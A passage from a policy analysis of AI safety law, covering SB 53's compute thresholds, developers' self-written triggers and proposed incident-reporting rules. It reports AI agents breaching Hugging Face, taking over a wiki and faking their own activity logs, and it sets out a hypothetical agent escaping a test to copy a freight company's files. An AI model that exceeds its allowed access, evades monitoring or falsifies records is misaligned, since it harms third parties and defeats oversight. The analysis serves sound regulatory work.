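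As algorithms become more efficient, whatever the cause, developers can reach the same capability with less compute and fall below a legal threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in roughly 15 months. The estimate is uncertain, but even with a threefold yearly gain, this would take just over two years.

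In the findings at the start of SB 53 (copy kept by ETO AGORA), legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Before Kaplan's disclosure, much of the research on thresholds was about the opposite problem, that they would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

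Both problems can occur together. A fixed threshold will gradually cover models that are no longer remarkable, while efficient models at the frontier may stay below it. Raising it would exempt some of the unremarkable models, but also more of the efficient ones. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, which would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a developer could drop out of coverage because a rival had trained a larger model.

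David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposal for a lower federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, arguing that it would impose costs on smaller developers and favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports him saying that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use. Kaplan's figures suggest a much smaller gap for many of those models. The concern about cost is still fair, but a revenue test or lighter duties can address it more directly than a high compute threshold.

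A developer close to the threshold has some reason to stay below it. Cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 would probably make little difference to the model. Economists would check whether developers do this by looking for bunching just below the threshold, but there are far fewer large models than French firms, and most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. An outsider who found a model just under 10^26 could infer very little about why it was there.

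### Chips built to fit export limits

The AI industry's clearest case of designing products to fit a threshold is Nvidia's response to US export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips used to train AI models. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, then designed versions that fell just outside the limits.

| Limit in force from | Chips it restricted | Nvidia's response |
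|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A processing score of at least 4,800, combined with a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second | A800 and H800, with links of 400 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | A score of at least 4,800 whatever the link speed, and some chips with lower scores | H20, with a score of 2,368 |
| April 2025 | The H20, and chips with similar memory or link speeds | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock |

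The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. The A800 had the same score but a slower link. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the link, which mattered less to its customers than the score. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

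The 2023 rule removed the link condition. It also considered a chip's score per unit of area, so that buyers could not escape the limit by combining many small, dense chips. Exporters of certain chips just below the main limit had to notify the government before shipping them. For a chip as dense as the H20, which scored 2,368, the restrictions began at a score of 2,400.

The H20 was much slower than Nvidia's best chips at the arithmetic used in training, but it had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters greatly when a model generates text, and reinforcement learning requires generating a lot of it. Arithmetic speed, which the limit restricted, was therefore becoming less important. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant licences, so later sales depended more on trade policy than on chip design.

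Nvidia's redesigns were lawful and done openly. They show that engineers can fit a product to a published number within months, and that the government may need a year or more to rewrite the rule each time. They are weaker evidence about how AI developers will respond to SB 53. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in sales if its chips crossed the limit, while a developer that crosses 10^26 operations mainly has to publish documents and report incidents. If a future law required developers to get permission before releasing a model above a compute threshold, their incentive to stay below it would be much closer to Nvidia's.

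### What counts as a release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it.

A developer might finish training a model in January, use it internally until June, invite 40 outside companies to test it in July, sell a preview to 200 customers in August, and offer it to everyone in October. The report would be due in August. The preview label doesn't change that, because the customers are third parties and are using the model. OpenAI published a safety report, known as a system card, for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and another for the full release in July.

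The July stage is harder to classify. If the 40 companies spend a few hours on tests and the rest of the month using the model to write their own software, the developer could still call the arrangement an evaluation. The exception depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, and the developer usually writes that purpose into the contract. A regulator could look instead at how much each company used the model and whether it paid.

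A substantial modification triggers the duty even if the model's name stays the same. But developers have considerable control over what "substantial" means, because the law requires a large developer's framework to explain how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. Suppose a developer treats a 10% improvement on its main tests as substantial, and then releases four updates that each bring 6%. None of them requires a report, although together they raise the score by about 26%. Comparing each update with the last version that had a report, instead of with the version just before it, would prevent this. The 90-day rule for layoffs works the same way.

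Even when the duty applies, the report can arrive on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object. The EU's Code of Practice goes further for its signatories. Kodama and Chen explain that it recommends giving evaluators, including independent outsiders, at least 20 business days with a model before release. A signatory can do without the outsiders if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This exemption is sensible for minor updates, but the developer is again the first to judge whether its model qualifies.

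### Internal deployment

In the example, the developer used its model for six months before anyone outside the company had access, and rules triggered by release would not apply during that period. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the Hugging Face breach began in internal evaluations. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the breach, so a duty that began at release would never have applied to that model.

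SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review its safety assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" for internal purposes, but the law doesn't define "extensively". It must send its summaries to Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

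The July version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal risk. Under the final law, only Cal OES receives summaries of these assessments, and they are confidential. Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of how a model evades monitoring could help attackers. But it also keeps employees, researchers and rival companies from pointing out what a developer has left out, and outsiders have few other ways to learn what a model does inside a company.

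EU law has a similar gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A developer could run a model for months on its own research and argue that the exclusion still applies. The argument would be weaker if the model were doing ordinary work, such as writing software that the company sells.

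Developers have reasons to use models internally first besides avoiding regulation. They have to test them, and a model that speeds up research is valuable long before it is ready for customers. But commercial pressure pushes companies to release models, and the cost of a transparency report is unlikely to stop them. Heavier duties at release could lead them to withhold models, particularly if the most profitable use of a model were to build the next one.

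Two proposals from November 2026, neither of which is law, would start duties earlier. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which happens almost entirely inside companies. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment and training among ten gaps in regulation.

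### Triggers that companies write for themselves

SB 53 leaves large developers to write their own frameworks, then makes those frameworks binding. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The framework may include triggers, such as a promise to add certain safeguards once a model reaches a given level of risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking such promises.

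The Midas Project's first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards against deception, sabotage and similar behaviour in such models. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

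OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests. The company admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

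On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards apply only if a model meets two conditions, so the company can release a model without safeguards if it finds that either condition is unmet. OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. A company in that position may be sincere, but it has little incentive to develop a better test. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks without help. That is relevant evidence, but it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached whatever level OpenAI had in mind when it wrote the framework.

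The second complaint is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier had its own safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

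OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, so it was not hiding that danger. But the Midas Project noted that this framework has no category for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face breach had made most pressing. Unless a model is assigned to a tier, people outside the company can't tell which safeguards it should have.

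A missing tier is easier to verify than a disputed condition, because anyone can check the system cards for it. OpenAI could have assigned tiers privately, and whether that would satisfy the law depends on what OpenAI promised in its framework. California's attorney general declined in February to confirm or deny any investigation, and no public ruling has settled either complaint. Both remain allegations by a campaigning group, supported by documents that OpenAI published.

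The law also allows a developer to change its triggers. A company that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If a model is about to reach a level that requires expensive safeguards, the company can raise the level, explain the change and stay within the law. Public criticism may deter this, and frameworks do need revision to stay current. But a company is also safer from fines if its promises are vague, so the law may discourage precise commitments that outsiders can check. Requiring developers to publish changes some weeks before releasing a model that benefits from them would prevent last-minute changes.

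### The case for compute, and the alternatives

Compute thresholds have survived these criticisms partly because they apply so early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats them as a first filter. Models above the threshold receive further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, which determines what precautions they need. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. On this view, covering some harmless models is a minor error because the later scrutiny will clear them, but missing a dangerous model is more serious because it never receives that scrutiny.

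SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. The possible tests differ on all three criteria.

| What decides coverage | When a developer knows | What outsiders could check | How a developer might stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Chip records and cloud bills | Trim the run or use methods the law doesn't count |
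| Revenue | After the year ends | Audited accounts | Delay sales |
| Capability | After training | Test results, if they can repeat the tests | Choose easy tests or test less |
| Spending and size of the company | Usually before training | Accounts and investment records | Divide the work among companies |
| A regulator's decision | When the regulator acts | The regulator's reasons | Tell the regulator as little as possible |

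Compute does well on the first two of the department's criteria, and could be easier to verify than it is now. The companies that own data centres know how many chips a customer used and for how long. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, notes that SB 1047 placed duties on these companies as well as on developers, while SB 53 covers developers alone. California therefore gave up a likely second source for checking developers' compute figures. That source would have been imperfect, because chip time gives only a rough total. The same commenter on the LessWrong post says Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an inspector would also need to know which format the developer had used.

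A capability threshold would track the danger more closely. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single scale that lets researchers compare models even when they were tested on different benchmarks. A legislature could set a threshold on such a scale, which would cover any model that reached it, however efficient. However, the developer would learn the score only after training, and a general score may reveal little about a specific danger such as help with weapons. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room there is for disagreement when a capability has no accepted measure.

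Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first of its two stages of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but listed drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning done in the second stage, so a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then keep improving its model.

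Rules that cover the whole company avoid many arguments about individual models. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists tests based on compute and revenue, as well as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million in yearly AI research spending and more than 500 AI staff. The fundraising test would reach a well-funded laboratory with no sales. But the initiative also requires that the company develop or control systems with frontier capabilities, which are difficult to measure, so that problem remains.

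The EU's power to designate models is the most direct way to cover an efficient model that falls below a numerical threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and can consider a model's abilities and how many businesses use it. Because officials can set the threshold aside, a developer cannot rely on avoiding the rules by designing a model to stay below it. Designation gives developers less certainty and officials more work, since officials must first find out that the model exists. It would do little about a capable model that a company never releases or mentions, unless the company already had to tell the regulator what it was training.

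## How proposed AI reporting designs hold up against known avoidance

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' breach of Hugging Face, and several proposals to widen the law followed. None had become law by early December 2026, so nobody knows how developers would respond to them. Experience in older industries shows how firms would try to avoid reporting, and some of the proposals leave fewer ways to do so than others.

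### What the proposals would change

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI (2025) had warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's own controls, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

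The Governor of California went further on 18 November, recommending baseline standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

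Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December. Her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), says the bill would extend incident reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the previous summer. Developers would have to report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. Developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would have to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders assigned by the state to work inside the company. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about it. *RTFB*, a review of the bill, adds that it would lower the compute threshold from 10^26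 to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would also put evaluators inside AI companies, though they would work for the government. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer.

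*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on how to implement SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices, and the state checks what they say about them. Ziosi and colleagues expect some early choices to shape the state's approach for years, including how it decides which incident reports need attention first.

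### The designs against the five responses

The table omits triage because it begins only after a report arrives and so does little to prevent avoidance. Every entry is an inference from the proposals' terms and from how firms behaved in other industries, because no AI law has yet produced compliance data of this kind.

| Response | SB 53 as enacted | OpenAI's request | State recommendations | AB 1 | SAFE AI Act draft |
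|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying under | Efficient models escape | No change | Little room if standards cover everyone | Smaller gap, new spending threshold | Depends on who it covers |
| Splitting | Affiliates' revenue combined, incidents not | Less to gain, as one break-in is enough | Less to gain for companies | Less to gain if one incident is enough | Less to gain, as liability covers each action |
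| Relabelling | Much room | Less room for break-ins, same room elsewhere | Depends on the definition | Less room | Labels matter less for liability |
| Not reporting | Small fines, few second sources | Little change | Outside testers may notice | Evaluators may notice, but only at large developers | Government evaluators may notice |
| Not looking | Clock starts at discovery | Duty to monitor | Outsiders test at every stage | Risk assessments and evaluators | Evaluators, and liability for harm |

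**Staying under the threshold.** SB 53's fixed compute threshold already misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the law as hard to update. AB 1 would cut the threshold tenfold and cover more of the 2026 models, but the cut would offset only about 15 months of algorithmic progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate.

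AB 1's spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which SB 53's revenue test misses. But a company could understate this spending more easily than its revenue, because revenue appears in audited accounts, while the company largely decides for itself which projects count as "frontier" research. A developer that spends $110 million could classify $15 million of it as ordinary product work and avoid having an evaluator. French companies similarly understated their headcounts when few people could check them. Applying standards to every company would remove the threshold, but it would also burden the small firms that thresholds are meant to spare.

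**Splitting.** SB 53 adds together affiliates' revenue but not related incidents, whereas the WARN Act adds together rounds of layoffs. This gap matters less under OpenAI's definition, which sets no minimum amount of damage. If one break-in is enough to require a report, a developer gains nothing by describing 1,000 break-ins as separate events. AB 1 would have the same advantage wherever it covers a loss of control regardless of the harm. A company could still divide its research spending between subsidiaries, unless the law counts them together.

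**Relabelling.** OpenAI's wording avoids SB 53's vaguest condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", but it is narrow because the conduct must threaten both a third party's security controls and its confidential information. It might not cover an agent that takes over a dormant public wiki, as OpenAI's agents did in Germany, if no confidential information is threatened, or an agent that hides its activity from its own developer, if no third party is threatened. As the US list of first-aid treatments showed, precise wording alone does not prevent avoidance. AB 1 targets a broader class of events, which leaves developers fewer alternative labels. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, a victim could seek compensation regardless of what the developer had called the event.

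**Not reporting.** A late amendment cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $2 million in lost business and legal trouble, and being caught hiding it would cost the same $2 million plus the fine. Reporting would then be cheaper only if the chance of being caught were above 67% with a $1 million fine, or above 17% with a $10 million fine. In Michigan, the chance of a citation for an unreported hospitalisation was only about 6%.

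Embedded evaluators would raise the chance of discovery, but not at developers below AB 1's spending threshold. OpenAI's request would help a developer learn of an incident but might not require it to tell anyone. A regular report would make it easier to notice when a developer stays silent. SB 27, a stricter California bill, includes a monthly report, according to Mowshowitz. If developers had to file it even when nothing had happened, it would provide the check that NHTSA gave up for automated vehicles.

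**Not looking.** Because SB 53's deadline starts at discovery, a developer can benefit from poor monitoring, as Ford did with its crash data, even without planning to. A duty to monitor addresses this directly. AB 1's assessments before internal use would also help, but they may not predict what the model does once it is in use.

### One incident under SB 53 and AB 1

Suppose that on 1 March an agent in a developer's internal hacking test finds a way onto the internet, gets into a freight company's server and copies customer files. Nobody is hurt. On 22 March an engineer reading old logs notices what happened.

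| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those trained with more than 10^25 |
| Who must report | Almost certainly nobody | Probably the developer |
| Deadline | None, or 6 April if the deception category applies | 23 March, if the clock starts at discovery |
| What Cal OES could check | Anything the freight company sends in, and a four-item report if there is one | The developer's report, an evaluator's account if the developer is large, and whatever an emergency order makes it disclose |

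Under SB 53, only the deception category could apply, as with the Hugging Face breach. The developer could reasonably conclude that the incident had not materially increased catastrophic risk and that it therefore had no duty to report. It might mention the incident in its next quarterly summary to Cal OES, but it decides how much detail to include. The freight company could report the incident through the state's public portal, though it might not know whose agent had broken in.

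AB 1 would probably require a report, since its sponsor intends it to cover incidents of this kind. But even with a 24-hour deadline, the report would arrive 22 days after the break-in, because the developer didn't know about it for the first 21. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to one saves two weeks, while better monitoring that caught the break-in after two days would have saved 19 days.

With an emergency order, Cal OES could ask for the agent's logs and compare them with the freight company's. Together, the logs would show when the break-in happened and what the agent took, but not when someone at the developer first suspected it. To find that out, Cal OES would need staff messages or an evaluator who had been there at the time.

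### Near misses and tests

The freight company's case is close to a near miss, an event that could have caused the harm a law aims to prevent but did not. SB 53 excludes most near misses because its definition depends heavily on injury. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they reveal hazards before anyone dies.

AI agents could produce far more near misses than airliners do. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a month. In 1,000 of them, an agent tries to reach a forbidden site and the safeguards stop it, and in 10 it gets through. If every attempt needed its own report, Cal OES would receive 1,010 reports a month from this developer alone. A better rule would require individual reports for the 10 successful attempts and a monthly count of the 1,000 blocked ones, similar to how NHTSA's crash-reporting order divides reports.

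The count of blocked attempts would still be useful. If it doubled in a month, the regulator would know to ask why, even though better monitoring might explain the increase. Voluntary reporting is less likely to work here than in aviation, because engineers have no equivalent of a pilot's licence that the regulator could use to reward them for coming forward.

Removing SB 53's evaluation exclusion would not by itself have made the freight company's case reportable, because the condition about catastrophic risk would still apply. Removing the exclusion could also discourage developers from testing for deception.

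A better approach would be to limit the exclusion to what happens inside the test. If a model deceives a simulated supervisor, the developer would not have to report it, because the test was meant to find that out. If the model reaches a real system outside the test, the exclusion would not apply, whatever the test's purpose. The owner of that system can often confirm whether the model reached it, whereas a test's purpose is recorded mainly in the developer's own documents.

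### Monitoring and logs

A duty to monitor is effective only if it defines monitoring well. A developer could technically comply by running a cheap detector that rarely raises an alert. Under Pfaff and Sanchirico's remedy, the developer would face a heavier penalty if an outsider revealed a break-in that adequate monitoring would have caught.

The regulator could also test the monitoring directly. An evaluator could stage a harmless break-in without warning the monitoring team and time how long they take to notice. Like a random inspection, this would measure performance without relying on what the company chooses to report.

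Logs need their own rules, which could specify which actions a developer must record and how long it must keep the records. The rules should also require a copy that the agents cannot alter, because OpenAI's agents reportedly faked parts of their activity logs. In the freight company's case, the engineer would have found nothing on 22 March if the developer had deleted its logs after two weeks.

Monitoring also takes more resources than any of the other duties. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said its stronger safeguards for training and evaluation needed "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute", and had delayed its research. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising these burdens, but its account is plausible because checking the work of thousands of agents takes computing power that could otherwise go to research.

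### Reports from victims and cloud companies

SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents but does not require victims to. Michigan's experience with hospital reports supports requiring them to. When an AI agent attacks a company's server, the company usually has its own log and, unlike the developer, has little reason to play down the agent's part. The company may still keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers, as companies often do after ordinary cyberattacks.

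Victims of an AI attack often can't tell which developer it came from. But few companies train frontier models, so Cal OES could send all of them the time and network address of the attack and ask whether it came from them. The developer responsible would then have to admit the attack or falsely deny it, and a false denial is riskier than saying nothing.

The state could also estimate how many incidents it was missing by matching victims' reports with developers' reports. The estimate would be rough, though, with only a dozen or so break-ins a year.

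Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could confirm how much of it a developer had used and perhaps whether its agents had sent unusual traffic to outside networks. They would know less about what a model had done, because they normally don't read their customers' logs, and they may be reluctant to report customers they want to keep. Requiring cloud companies to report would therefore help more with verifying compute thresholds than with uncovering incidents. It would also miss developers that use their own data centres.

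### Employees who speak up

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them a channel for anonymous internal reports.

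The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late amendments removed contractors from this protection. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that the amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" overstates the problem, because the law still covers risk staff, who are among the people most likely to know about an incident. But excluding contractors matters if developers use them to test models.

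In the earlier example, when the law protected and rewarded all 10 witnesses to a hidden injury, the chance that at least one spoke up rose to 40%. If the law covered only three of them, the chance would be 20%.

Protection also depends on what the employee reveals. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report this break-in, so staying silent about it doesn't violate the law, and few people would call it a catastrophic danger. An engineer who told the attorney general might therefore have no protection under SB 53, even if she worked on risk, though California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably suspected a crime. If AB 1 made the incident reportable, hiding it would be a violation and a covered employee could safely reveal it. A wider definition of an incident would therefore extend whistleblower protection, in addition to AB 1's direct improvements to that protection.

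### Evaluators inside the company

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that auditors may depend on the companies they examine. METR and Redwood Research may have done excellent work on the Hugging Face breach within the limits they agreed with OpenAI, but a company that sets the scope of an investigation can exclude the most awkward questions.

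Under AB 1 the state would assign the evaluators, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. California has also passed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Evaluators would still need the company's help to navigate its systems, and some may hope to work there later, which is a real concern in such a small field. Since contributing to Ziosi and colleagues' report on California's law, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of bias in the report, but a rule could require evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had evaluated.

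Evaluators could not read everything either. If 10 of a million tasks in a month included a break-in, an evaluator who read 10,000 at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. They would do better to test the company's monitoring and read the cases it flags, using random samples to check how many it misses. There is no direct evidence yet that embedded evaluators make AI companies report more. The random inspections that reduced injuries in California are encouraging, but those inspectors only visited, so they had less opportunity to grow close to the firms than embedded evaluators would.

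### Too many reports, and reports that leak

Wider definitions and shorter deadlines would produce more reports, many of them premature. If the fines for failing to report were also heavy, developers might report almost everything, as banks do in Takáts's model. California is far from this, since SB 53 has produced few reports, if any. A broad near-miss rule with large fines could change that within a year or two.

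Triage would help if it relied on facts that a developer can state within a day, such as whether an agent reached someone else's system, whether the agent is still running and whether anyone is in danger. Cal OES could act at once if any answer was "yes" and sort the other reports later. If triage relied instead on the developer's own severity rating, developers could argue about that label too.

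A report can also do harm if it leaks. After 24 hours, the weakness that let an agent into the freight company's server might still be open, and anyone who read a full account could use it too. SB 53 already limits this risk. According to CounselStack, which reproduces the law's reporting section, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and Cal OES must consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing them on. From January 2027, Cal OES must also publish an anonymised summary each year.

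These protections weaken the case for fully exempting sensitive incidents from reporting, especially if the first report can leave out the technical details. The affected company should get a warning at the same time, because it is the one that can fix the vulnerability.

### Whether stricter rules protect large developers

Darren Kimura, a company chief executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI may already have the systems and resources to absorb the cost of stricter rules, while its competitors may not. On this view, OpenAI's request would help it keep its lead. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1's meaningful restrictions would apply only to frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

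Both arguments have some force, because the cost depends on the duty. An incident report costs little to write, so it is unlikely to keep a rival out of the market, but an evaluator might. If accommodating one cost every large developer $5 million a year, that would be 5% of the research budget of a company spending $100 million, but 0.05% for one spending $10 billion. A company spending $99 million would also have a reason to stop there, just as French firms have a reason to stop at 49 employees. AB 1's lighter duties for smaller frontier developers protect companies well below the threshold but don't help those about to cross it. The state could reduce the jump in cost at the threshold by charging for evaluators in proportion to research spending and by starting with part-time evaluators at companies that have just crossed it.
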